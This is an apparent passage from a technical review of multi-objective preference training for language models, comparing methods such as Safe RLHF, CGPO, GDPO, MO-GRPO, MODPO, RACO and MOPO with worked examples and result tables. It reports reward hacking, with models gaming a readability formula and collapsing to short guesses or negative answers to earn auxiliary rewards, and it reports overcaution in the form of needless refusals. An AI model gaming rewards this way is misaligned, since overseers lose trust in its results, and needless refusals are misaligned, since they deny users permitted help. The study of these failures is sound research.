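This advantage comes from keeping the objectives separate, and it is also available with DPO. If the developer kept a score for each objective, a short script can work out the winner of every pair under new weights, and the developer can then run DPO on the rebuilt pairs. Ivison and colleagues' best DPO model used pairs built in much this way, from the average of GPT-4's separate ratings. A binary label for each objective is less useful because it doesn't record the size of the difference. If A was more helpful and B was safer, the labels alone don't determine the winner, so the developer would need a rule such as "the safer response wins", or reward models to estimate the differences and label the pairs.

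Separate questions also seem to produce cleaner labels. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had annotators rank responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The annotators agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. PPO training on the overall preferences made the model clearly more helpful, but improved harmlessness much less than the team's own method did. (That method differed in its training algorithm as well as its labels.)

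### What a weighted sum can miss

Scalarisation turns several rewards into one number that PPO or GRPO can maximise, usually by taking a weighted sum. A developer can train with different weights to trace out a Pareto front, the set of policies that can't improve on one objective without losing on another. But weighted sums don't always lead to the responses a developer would want.

A borderline request might have three possible responses. A full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and a careful partial answer scores 0.45 on both. Neither of the other responses beats the partial answer on both objectives, but for any weights that sum to 1, one of them has a weighted score of at least 0.5, so the partial answer never has the highest score. If the reference model gives each response a third of the time, β is 0.1 and the weights are equal, the optimal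 RLHF policy gives the partial answer 23% of the time and each of the others 38%. No choice of weights would raise the partial answer above its original third.

This is the right result for average scores. A policy that gives full answers half the time and refusals the other half averages 0.5 on both objectives, which beats 0.45. If the policy network is flexible enough to mix responses in this way, the averages it can reach form a convex set, and every point on the set's Pareto front maximises some weighted sum, possibly tied with other points. Weighted sums are therefore enough for a developer who cares only about averages. But a refusal to one user doesn't make up for a harmful answer to another, so a developer who cares about each response needs a different rule.

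One such rule scores each response by the lower of its two rewards, which gives the partial answer 0.45 and the others 0. Reinforcement learning can use almost any rule of this kind because it only needs a score for each finished response. Online DPO can use such rules too, by marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Safe RLHF replaces the weight with a limit on harm. Dai and colleagues train a reward model R on the helpfulness comparisons and a separate cost model C on the harmlessness comparisons. They then look for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost stays below a threshold:

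$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

where d sets how strict the limit is. In practice a KL penalty applies as well.

A limit on cost is only meaningful if zero marks the boundary between safe and harmful responses, and comparisons alone can't establish that. The annotators therefore also labelled each response as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories of harm. The cost model's loss includes an extra term, −log σ(C) for a harmful response and −log σ(−C) for a safe one. This has the same effect as comparing each response with an imaginary one on the boundary, whose cost is zero. A positive cost then means a response is probably harmful. In the third round of training, the cost model classified about 86% of test responses correctly, so limiting the cost only approximately limits real harm.

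The team enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The policy trains on R − λC, and λ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. At any moment this is an ordinary weighted sum, but the algorithm adjusts the weight to meet the limit the developer chose.

Finding the weight by hand can be awkward. Suppose a full answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, and β is 0.1. The developer will accept an average cost of up to −0.8, which allows full answers at most 10% of the time. If the reference model gives each response half the time, meeting this limit requires a λ of about 0.61. With a λ of 0.5, the policy would still give full answers half the time. If the reference model gives full answers 90% of the time, λ has to be about 0.72.

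Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. In each round they collected new comparisons of the current model's responses, and from the second round onwards they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The share of responses that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges found the final model much more helpful. These figures include the benefit of new human labels in every round, and the study did not include a DPO model for comparison.

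The team also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still not as well as Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ should give the same policy, because the two problems then have the same optimum. Either the best weight lay between the values they tried, or changing the weight during training helps PPO reach a good policy, and the published results don't show which.

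Because the limit applies to the average, Safe RLHF has the same weakness as a weighted sum. In the example with the partial answer, a requirement that safety average at least 0.45 would still favour a mixture of 55% full answers and 45% refusals. Dai and colleagues had wanted every response to satisfy the limit, but switched to the average because a guarantee for every response is hard to optimise. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a 2026 paper on adjusting the trade-off while a model generates text, describes two later alternatives: HC-RLHF, which requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

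### Separate judges for separate tasks

A single set of reward weights also has to serve every kind of prompt. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) point out that weights of 90% for helpfulness and 10% for harmlessness might suit ordinary questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. Constrained generative policy optimisation (CGPO), the method they developed at Meta, sorts prompts into tasks, such as general chat, maths and coding, or requests with harmful intent, and gives each task its own reward model and training settings.

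Each task also has a set of judges that pass or fail individual responses. Some judges are programs that check a maths answer, run code on tests or count paragraphs. Others are language models that check for unsafe content, factual errors or needless refusals. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, and a response that fails any judge counts as a violation, however high its reward. The constraint therefore applies to each response instead of an average.

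The team tried three ways of updating the policy:

- The policy-gradient version gives a violation a reward of zero. Any other response gets σ(r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ)), where ȳ is a stored baseline answer to the same prompt. This puts rewards for different prompts on a common scale, which raw Bradley–Terry scores don't have.
- The fine-tuning version keeps the highest-scoring response that passed and trains on it as a supervised example.
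- The online DPO version pairs the highest-scoring response that passed with the lowest-scoring one that failed.

All three updates add the gradients from different tasks using preset task weights, so CGPO doesn't entirely remove the need to choose weights.

The table shows results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, in percent. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems.

| Test | DPO | PPO | CGPO, policy gradient | CGPO, fine-tuning | CGPO, online DPO |
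|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| IFEval | 79 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| MATH | 45 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| HumanEval, no examples in prompt | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four examples in prompt | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| Unsafe responses (lower is better) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Needless refusals (lower is better) | 17 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

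The paper's abstract reports a 7.4% improvement over PPO on AlpacaEval 2, and *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, repeats that figure. But the results in the table imply an improvement of 18.4 points for the fine-tuning version and 1.1 points for the policy-gradient version. The survey also notes that running several reward models and judges increases the compute CGPO needs.

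PPO's large drop on HumanEval probably came more from a change in how the model presented its answers than from a loss of programming ability. The model still solved 66% of the problems when the prompt contained four examples.

The comparison is weak evidence on whether separate reward models help. PPO used one reward model trained on all the preference data, but PPO and DPO also lacked CGPO's judges, which supplied extra information such as correct maths answers and coding tests. When the team removed the judges from CGPO's policy-gradient version but kept everything else, including the separate reward models, its coding score without examples in the prompt also collapsed after about 180 steps. On coding, at least, the judges rather than the separate reward models prevented the collapse.

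CGPO also showed a trade-off between safety and needless refusals. The policy-gradient version refused least but was unsafe most often, while the online DPO version refused most and was unsafe least often. The fine-tuning version did at least as well as both DPO and PPO on these two measures. It also had CGPO's best chat scores, which therefore came from better feedback on fresh samples, without a policy-gradient algorithm like PPO or GRPO.

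DPO was still useful as a first step for CGPO, which did better on nearly every test when it started from a model trained with DPO for 3,000 steps than when it started from a supervised fine-tuned model. Starting from a model with 14,000 steps of DPO improved the initial score but not the final one, and several scores fell late in training.

### What GRPO does to a sum of rewards

GRPO has a different problem because it normalises rewards after adding them up. The table compares it with a method that normalises each reward separately before adding them. In this example, a prompt has four responses, and each response gets two rewards of 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for the required format.

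| Response | Correct | Format | Sum | GRPO advantage | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO gives the first three responses equal credit. Normalising each reward separately gives the correct answer more credit, because only one response in the group was correct while two had the right format.

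Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe a related loss of information between groups. If a prompt has two responses with total rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them the same advantages as if the totals were 0 and 2. A response that earns both rewards should arguably produce a larger update than one that earns only one, but GRPO removes this difference when it divides by the standard deviation. DPO has a similar limitation, because a pair's label is the same whether the winner is ahead on one objective or both.

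Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group, adds the results and then rescales them across the whole batch. The response that earned both rewards now gets twice the advantage. GDPO doesn't recover everything that GRPO loses. If three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, they all have the same total. With equal weights, their normalised rewards cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing from that group under GDPO either, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO helps in this case.

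The GDPO experiments used rewards that a program can check, so they involved no human preferences. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to call software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It followed the required format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also fix the two-response example, but a model trained that way never learned the format.

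In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed normalising each reward separately, for a slightly different reason. When GRPO adds rewards, the one that varies most has the most influence. If two unrelated rewards have equal nominal weights but standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the GRPO advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on the policy. With separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.71.

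They showed this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised the readability score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.67 to 0.90, while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model wrote simplified English instead of Japanese, and the readability formula rated it 0.99. GPT-4o-mini preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for MO-GRPO. The readability formula was a bad reward for text that isn't Japanese. Separate normalisation kept it from outweighing the accuracy score but didn't fix the formula itself.

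Normalising each reward separately also changes what a weight means. In an ordinary weighted sum, a weight sets how much of one reward is worth a unit of the other. After separate normalisation, it sets how much a difference in a reward counts relative to how much that reward varies within the group. If all the answers to a prompt are almost equally safe, tiny differences in their safety scores can count as much as large differences in helpfulness.

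### When the easier reward takes over

Changing the weights may have little effect if one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained models on maths with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The models learned to keep their answers short within about 100 steps, at first by giving up some accuracy. Halving the weight on the length reward barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, but cutting it to a quarter of its original value had a clear effect.

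Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model had scored 55.4% but exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, instead adjust the weights during training. They trained a model to evaluate other models' answers using four rewards, and found that the formatting reward stopped improving after around 50 steps. Their method sets a target for each reward and raises the weight of any reward below its target, much as Safe RLHF raises λ when costs are too high.

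*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) shows that optimising a sum of rewards can sacrifice the main one. Its theoretical example has a main reward, such as correctness, and an easier auxiliary reward, such as brevity. The first kind of response is always brief but correct only 10% of the time. The second kind is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. With equal weights, the first kind earns 0.55 on average and the second earns 0.505. In this simplified model, a policy trained with GRPO ends up always giving the first kind, even if it starts out strongly favouring the second.

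So far the only problem is a badly chosen objective, since equal weights make the brief response worth more. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would favour the careful response by 0.83 to 0.19. But GRPO can cancel the effect of those weights on hard problems. If none of four responses is correct and two are brief, the weighted rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. After normalisation the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if brevity had a weight of 0.9.

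Li and colleagues tested this on two Qwen3 models. One auxiliary reward was for answers under 200 tokens, though models trained only for correctness averaged more than 300. The other was for negative final answers, which imitated a flaw in a grading program. The table shows the percentage of maths problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Rewards used in training | 1.7B, brief | 4B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, negative |
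|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.0 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 5.1 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 14.0 | 22.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Auxiliary reward only if correct | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

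With equal weights on correctness and brevity, both models stopped reasoning and gave guesses about nine tokens long. A small weight on the auxiliary reward protected only the larger model, and only from the negative-answer reward. Normalising the rewards separately didn't help. Taking the lower of the two rewards, which would have fixed the earlier example with the partial answer, also mostly failed. This rule gives no reward for a correct answer that is too long, so it removes much of the incentive to work through a problem.

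The last row is the team's own method, trust-anchored gating. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, a correct but long one gets 0.5, and a correct and brief one gets 1. Compared with training on correctness alone, this kept most of the accuracy and made the 4-billion-parameter model's responses 44% shorter. The method resembles Liu and colleagues' conditional reward but adds a way to choose which reward comes first. Before the main run, the team trains briefly on each reward alone and picks the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. The team picked correctness every time this way, although a reward that barely changes the policy isn't necessarily a good one.

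These failures are probably more extreme than most developers would see. Liu and colleagues also gave correctness and brevity equal weights, but their limit of 4,000 tokens left room for many correct answers. Accuracy fell only modestly on the hardest tests and rose on others. Gating is suited to cases where one objective clearly comes first, as correctness does over brevity. Developers who want a model to be both helpful and harmless may not want either objective to override the other completely.

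Online DPO wouldn't avoid the problem by itself. If it ranks responses by the same weighted sum of rewards, a short wrong answer beats a long wrong answer whenever brevity has a positive weight, and the pair's label doesn't record how small the difference in reward was.

### Two goals in one label

The best-known head-to-head result on two objectives comes from Xu and colleagues (not the Meta team behind CGPO), who compared PPO with DPO on dialogue and coding. They used Dai and colleagues' preference data, in which each pair of responses has one label for helpfulness and another for safety, and each response is marked as safe or unsafe. To get a single label for each pair, they preferred the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise.

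The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. Helpfulness is the average score from Dai and colleagues' reward model, relative to Beaver, the model they released. "Safe start" means the model was first trained on safe responses from the same dataset.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| PPO | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO, safe start | +4.47 | 99.6% |
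| PPO, no pairs with two unsafe responses | +5.88 | 92.6% |
| PPO, only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response | −8.04 | 94.9% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO, safe start | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| DPO, safe start, no pairs with two unsafe responses | +2.46 | 80.8% |
| DPO, safe start, only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, first round | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |

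PPO did well on both helpfulness and safety, while each version of DPO did well on at most one. DPO was most helpful after the team removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, but nearly a fifth of its responses were then unsafe. Iterative DPO became almost perfectly safe without becoming helpful.

The choice of pairs affected PPO too. When only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response remained, the merged label always favoured the safe one, so it contained no information about helpfulness. The PPO model then often refused to answer, and DPO did better than PPO on both measures.

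PPO appears to have received a single reward in this experiment, although the experiment is sometimes taken as evidence for separate rewards. Xu and colleagues don't explicitly state what reward it received, but they write that they merged the two preferences for these experiments, and they explain the refusals by saying that "the reward model focuses solely on safety" after filtering. Both remarks suggest one reward model trained on the merged labels. PPO's advantage therefore came from handling two goals under a fixed trade-off, and the experiment doesn't test whether a developer could adjust that trade-off later.

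One reward model can represent this particular rule fairly well by scoring safe responses far above unsafe ones and ranking the safe ones by helpfulness. It may even be enough to match a system with separate models, such as Beaver, which Safe RLHF trained using a reward model and a cost model. When Xu and colleagues ran PPO with one reward model on Llama 1 7B, from the same family as Beaver, the result was slightly more helpful than Beaver (+0.66) and safe 98.6% of the time, compared with 89.6% for Beaver. The training set-ups differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of one reward against two, but it gives no sign that two were necessary.

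The reason iterative DPO stayed so unhelpful is less clear. It lacked only one of RLHF's three ingredients, the reinforcement learning algorithm, so its poor result could be evidence for PPO itself. But the policy generated new responses only once per round, for four rounds, far less often than in Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO. Xu and colleagues also replaced the reference model after every round, the shortcut that Kim and colleagues warn against. A fully online DPO run on the same merged labels would help settle this, but neither team tried one.

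## Whether DPO can be extended to several objectives

Xu and colleagues trained their DPO models on one merged label per pair, so the models' poor balance of helpfulness and safety doesn't show what DPO can do when the objectives are kept separate. Rebuilding the pairs for new weights requires a numerical score for every objective, but many datasets contain only a preference label for each. Several methods extend DPO to use those labels.

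### A margin for the other objectives

Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, trains on pairs labelled for one objective and brings in the others through their rewards. Suppose a developer has pairs labelled for helpfulness and a reward model r_s for safety, and wants the best policy for the weighted sum w_h r_h + w_s r_s. The derivation of DPO works for any reward, including this sum, so

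$$w_h r_h + w_s r_s = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Solving for the helpfulness reward gives

$$r_h = \frac{1}{w_h}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - w_s r_s + \beta \log Z(x)\right)$$

The helpfulness labels depend only on the difference in r_h between two responses, so Z(x) cancels as it did before. With a trainable policy in place of π*, the loss is

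$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_h}\,\Delta - \frac{w_s}{w_h}\big(r_s(x,y_w) - r_s(x,y_l)\big)\right)\right]$$

where Δ is the log ratio of policy to reference probability for the more helpful response, minus the log ratio for the other. The second term is the margin. If the more helpful response is also safer, the policy has to favour it more strongly than it otherwise would. If it is less safe, the policy may have to favour the other response.

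For example, suppose both weights are 0.5 and β is 0.1. Response A's helpfulness reward is 1 higher than B's, so annotators call A more helpful 73% of the time, but its safety reward is 2 lower. The loss is lowest when 0.2Δ + 2 = 1, so Δ = −5. The policy therefore makes A about 150 times less likely relative to B than the reference model did, although most of the helpfulness labels favour A. RLHF would reach the same answer, because A's combined reward is 0.5 lower than B's, and dividing −0.5 by β gives −5.

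MODPO still needs a reward model for every objective except one. Each can be an ordinary reward model or the implicit reward of a policy trained with DPO, and Zhou and colleagues found little difference between the two. The developer trains these models once and reuses them for every set of weights, but must train a new policy each time the weights change.

Zhou and colleagues also show how to do without human labels at this stage, so that all the information about preferences comes from the reward models. If a coin flip decides which response in each pair counts as preferred, the best prediction is always 50%. With the full reward r as the margin, the loss is then lowest when βΔ equals the difference in r, which is the condition for the optimal RLHF policy. The reward r can be any score for a finished response, including the lower of two rewards.

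### MODPO against PPO

Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with PPO trained on a weighted sum of rewards, using models with 7 billion parameters. The first task was safety, with 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset that labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The second was answering questions from Wikipedia passages, where the policy had to satisfy general human preferences as well as a reward for relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. They trained a separate policy for each of six weightings on the first task and four on the second.

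In one version of the safety test, two existing reward models were used both to relabel the data and to score the results. MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as PPO's overall. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness, but PPO was slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because reinforcement learning easily finds the strategy of refusing to answer. With the original human labels and GPT models as judges, MODPO had better trade-offs than PPO. It also did better for all three pairs of objectives in question answering, at a similar KL divergence.

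Training one policy for the safety task took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with PPO. For question answering, the figures were 9.4 and 34.0. The saving grows with the number of weightings, since both methods need a separate run for each.

The PPO baseline was probably not well tuned. Zhou and colleagues gave both methods the same learning rate and a batch size of 64, the size at which Xu and colleagues' PPO models did badly on programming (though not on dialogue). In question answering, MODPO scored higher than PPO on the same reward models that PPO had trained on, which suggests that PPO did not fully optimise its objective, as in Rafailov and colleagues' film review experiment.

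### When the gradients conflict

A simpler extension, which needs no reward models, is to compute a DPO loss for each objective and minimise a weighted sum of the losses. This isn't equivalent to using a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose response A's reward is 1 higher than response B's for helpfulness and 4 lower for safety. Equal weights on the rewards put A behind by 1.5. Equal weights on the losses make the policy fit the average of the rates at which A is preferred on each objective, 73% and 2%, which puts A behind by only about 0.5. Large differences therefore count for less than they should. Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO consistently beat weighted losses on the safety task, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of learning from two noisy sets of labels at once.

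Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, keep the weighted losses but change the update. Their method, RACO, is for cases where a step that reduces the weighted loss makes one objective worse. It searches within a fixed distance of the weighted gradient for the direction that most improves whichever objective gains least. An earlier method, conflict-averse gradient descent, does the same, but its correction can favour a minor objective too much. RACO therefore caps each objective's coefficient in the correction at the weight the developer chose.

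A model with two parameters can show the effect. Suppose the main objective, with a weight of 0.8, improves fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the minor one, with a weight of 0.2, improves fastest in the direction (−1, 1). The correction can be at most 0.8 times as long as the weighted gradient, the limit Chen and colleagues used for some models. The last two columns show how fast each objective improves.

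| Update | Direction | Main objective | Minor objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted losses | (0.60, 0.20) | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Conflict-averse, no cap | (0.31, 0.61) | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| RACO | (0.66, 0.70) | +0.66 | +0.05 |

Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Such points are also Pareto-critical, meaning that, to a first approximation, no small change to the model can improve every objective. They may still not be on the Pareto front, and the proof assumes that every step uses the whole dataset rather than a small batch. The theorem also covers ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss, which is RACO with the correction set to zero, and the bound is better in that case. The case for preferring RACO to plain weighted losses therefore rests on its experiments rather than on the theorem.

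One experiment used about 93,000 pairs of forum-post summaries, with human labels for quality and a second label that always favoured the shorter summary. The two labels disagreed on 60% of the pairs. On Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, RACO had the best trade-offs between quality and conciseness across five weightings of the two. On the Llama model with a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

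These scores measure how strongly the policy favours the preferred summary in held-out pairs. When the two labels disagree, a pair's scores for quality and conciseness add up to 1 whatever the policy does. Any rise in the combined score must therefore come from the other 40% of pairs, where the better summary was also shorter. A second test, on quality and faithfulness, scored newly written summaries instead, and RACO again had the better trade-offs.

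On BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of two baselines: weighted DPO losses and AMoPO, another variant that needs no reward model. The comparison covered four models with about 4 billion parameters. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons. With lower weights it sometimes lost, winning as few as 43%. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-5.1 had instructions to put harmlessness first, while RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness. They left out methods that sample during training, including reinforcement learning.

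### Floors instead of weights

In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (MOPO), Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) set a limit like the one in Safe RLHF, but from preference pairs alone. Their method maximises how often the policy's responses beat comparison responses on a main objective, less a KL penalty, while keeping the win rate on every other objective above a floor b. With one secondary objective, the optimal policy is

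$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,(p(y) + \lambda q(y))/\tau}$$

where p(y) and q(y) are the response's win rates on the main and secondary objectives and τ is the KL coefficient. As in Safe RLHF, the multiplier λ rises while the policy is below the floor. MOPO uses this formula to work out how much more or less likely each stored response should become, then trains the policy to imitate the stored responses in those proportions.

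Suppose that 90% of annotators find A more helpful than B and 90% find B safer. The reference model gives each response half the time, and the comparison responses are split the same way. If a tie counts as half a win, A has a win rate of 70% on helpfulness and 30% on safety, and B has the reverse. With τ = 0.1 and no floor on safety, the policy gives A 98% of the time, and its safety win rate is 31%. Requiring a safety win rate of at least 60% cuts A's share to 25%, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.27.

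Because the right floor is usually unknown, the practical algorithm resets it at regular intervals to a fraction of the win rate that a recent policy achieved. This prevents a sudden loss on a secondary objective but allows a gradual one. With a fraction of 0.9, a win rate of 60% could fall to 54% and then to 49% while still meeting each floor. At each reset, the algorithm also replaces the reference model, which is the shortcut that Kim and colleagues warn against.

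Agnihotri and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on three objectives and scored the results with reward models. RiC, one of their baselines, puts the desired reward scores in the prompt. PARM takes the user's weights for the objectives as an input.

| Training | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| RLHF, harmlessness only | −0.79 | 0.42 | −0.92 |
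| RLHF, humour only | −0.81 | −0.40 | 0.53 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| RiC | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| DPO, only pairs where objectives agree | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.09 |

MOPO beat the other DPO-based methods on all three objectives. The abstract describes it as Pareto-dominating the baselines, but PARM was more harmless in this test and scored slightly better than MOPO in some two-objective tests. The RLHF results show only that a policy trained on one reward neglects the others. The team didn't run RLHF on a combination of rewards and relied instead on RiC, a baseline that had outperformed it in earlier work.

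### Choosing which labels to collect

RACO and MOPO both need labels for every objective, so annotation costs rise with the number of objectives. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these costs in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*. Their method, OGC-DPO, can request a safety label for one pair and a helpfulness label for another.

The method scores each label request by multiplying two numbers. The first is the gap between the policy's preference, taken from its implicit reward, and a small model's prediction of the label. The second measures how much the resulting update would differ from those of earlier labels for the same objective. If the policy favours the first response with 85% confidence, and the small model predicts 90% for helpfulness and 20% for safety, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.65. The safety label would probably change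 the policy more, so the method is more likely to request it. A pair scores zero when the policy and the small model both give 50%, even though its label is as uncertain as possible.

In each of six rounds, the policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs. The method then chose 300 labels to collect, at random in the first round. Existing reward models supplied the labels, and the policy was trained on them with RACO's update rule. This was a form of iterative DPO because the policy generated new responses in every round. The table gives the average reward for OGC-DPO, followed by the best result from three other ways of choosing labels.

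| Dataset | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF (2 objectives) | 10.72 / 9.37 | 8.71 / 8.27 | 9.66 / 9.42 |
| UltraFeedback (4 objectives) | 80.01 / 79.80 | 78.70 / 78.60 | 75.46 / 75.22 |
| HelpSteer (5 objectives) | 69.55 / 69.46 | 69.67 / 69.44 | 67.97 / 67.92 |

The gains on SafeRLHF are the most convincing. OGC-DPO's lowest score across the objectives was also higher there than any other method's, at 7.66 on the Llama model against 5.30 for the next best. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, most of the gains are no larger than the reported spread, which comes from repeating the evaluation, not the training. Choosing labels at random was the best alternative on SafeRLHF for all three models. The other two methods needed labels for every objective on each pair they chose, so they covered fewer pairs. This would matter less if labelling a pair for all the objectives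 cost the same as labelling it for one.

Excluding pairs on which the objectives disagreed lowered the average reward for every model on every dataset. These pairs made up at least half of those OGC-DPO selected on SafeRLHF. In one example, both responses refused to help with a phishing website, but one also offered help with a legitimate site. That response scored 16.9 points higher on helpfulness and 6.2 points lower on harmlessness. A filter that kept only pairs on which the objectives agreed would discard this one, although the policy can learn from it how to refuse more helpfully.

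### Changing the weights after training

A developer can also train one policy for each objective and take a weighted average of the models' parameters, an approach known as rewarded soups. To put a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, for example, the developer adds 0.6 times each parameter of the helpful model to 0.4 times the matching parameter of the safe one. The developer can produce a policy for new weights by repeating this arithmetic, without further training.

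The formula for the optimal policy helps to explain why this can work. If π_h and π_s are the optimal policies for helpfulness and safety, with the same reference model and β, the optimal policy for the weighted sum of rewards is

$$\pi_w(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_h(y|x)^{w}\, \pi_s(y|x)^{1-w}$$

In the previous section's example, response A scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and B scored 0.5 and 0.8. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, A's log odds against B are +4 under the helpful policy and −6 under the safe one. Weighting these by 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety gives 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, so each response has a probability of 50%. This is correct because their weighted rewards are equal.

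Averaging parameters would give exactly this result if log probabilities, up to normalisation, changed linearly with the parameters. In a neural network, that is only roughly true for small changes. Zhou and colleagues tested averaging with two DPO-trained policies on the safety task, and MODPO consistently gave better trade-offs. Averaging still takes much less compute when a developer wants many weightings, because two training runs cover all of them.

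Another option is to train one policy that takes the weights as an input. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues do this with online DPO in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a related method for image generators in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*. During training, the model receives a description of which image in a pair won on each objective, such as appearance or fidelity to the prompt. When generating an image, a user can ask for a win on particular objectives and adjust how strongly each one counts. This step needs no reward model, but the method hasn't been shown to work for language models.

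### What follows for reinforcement learning

| Method | Preference information needed | New weights without retraining | Comparison with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | Pairs for one objective, reward models for the rest | No | PPO on the same weighted rewards, probably not well tuned |
| RACO | Labelled pairs for every objective | No | None |
| MOPO | Labelled pairs for every objective | No | RLHF on one reward at a time |
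| OGC-DPO | Selected labels for each objective | No | None |
| Merged DPO models | Labelled pairs for every objective | Yes | The same PPO runs as MODPO |

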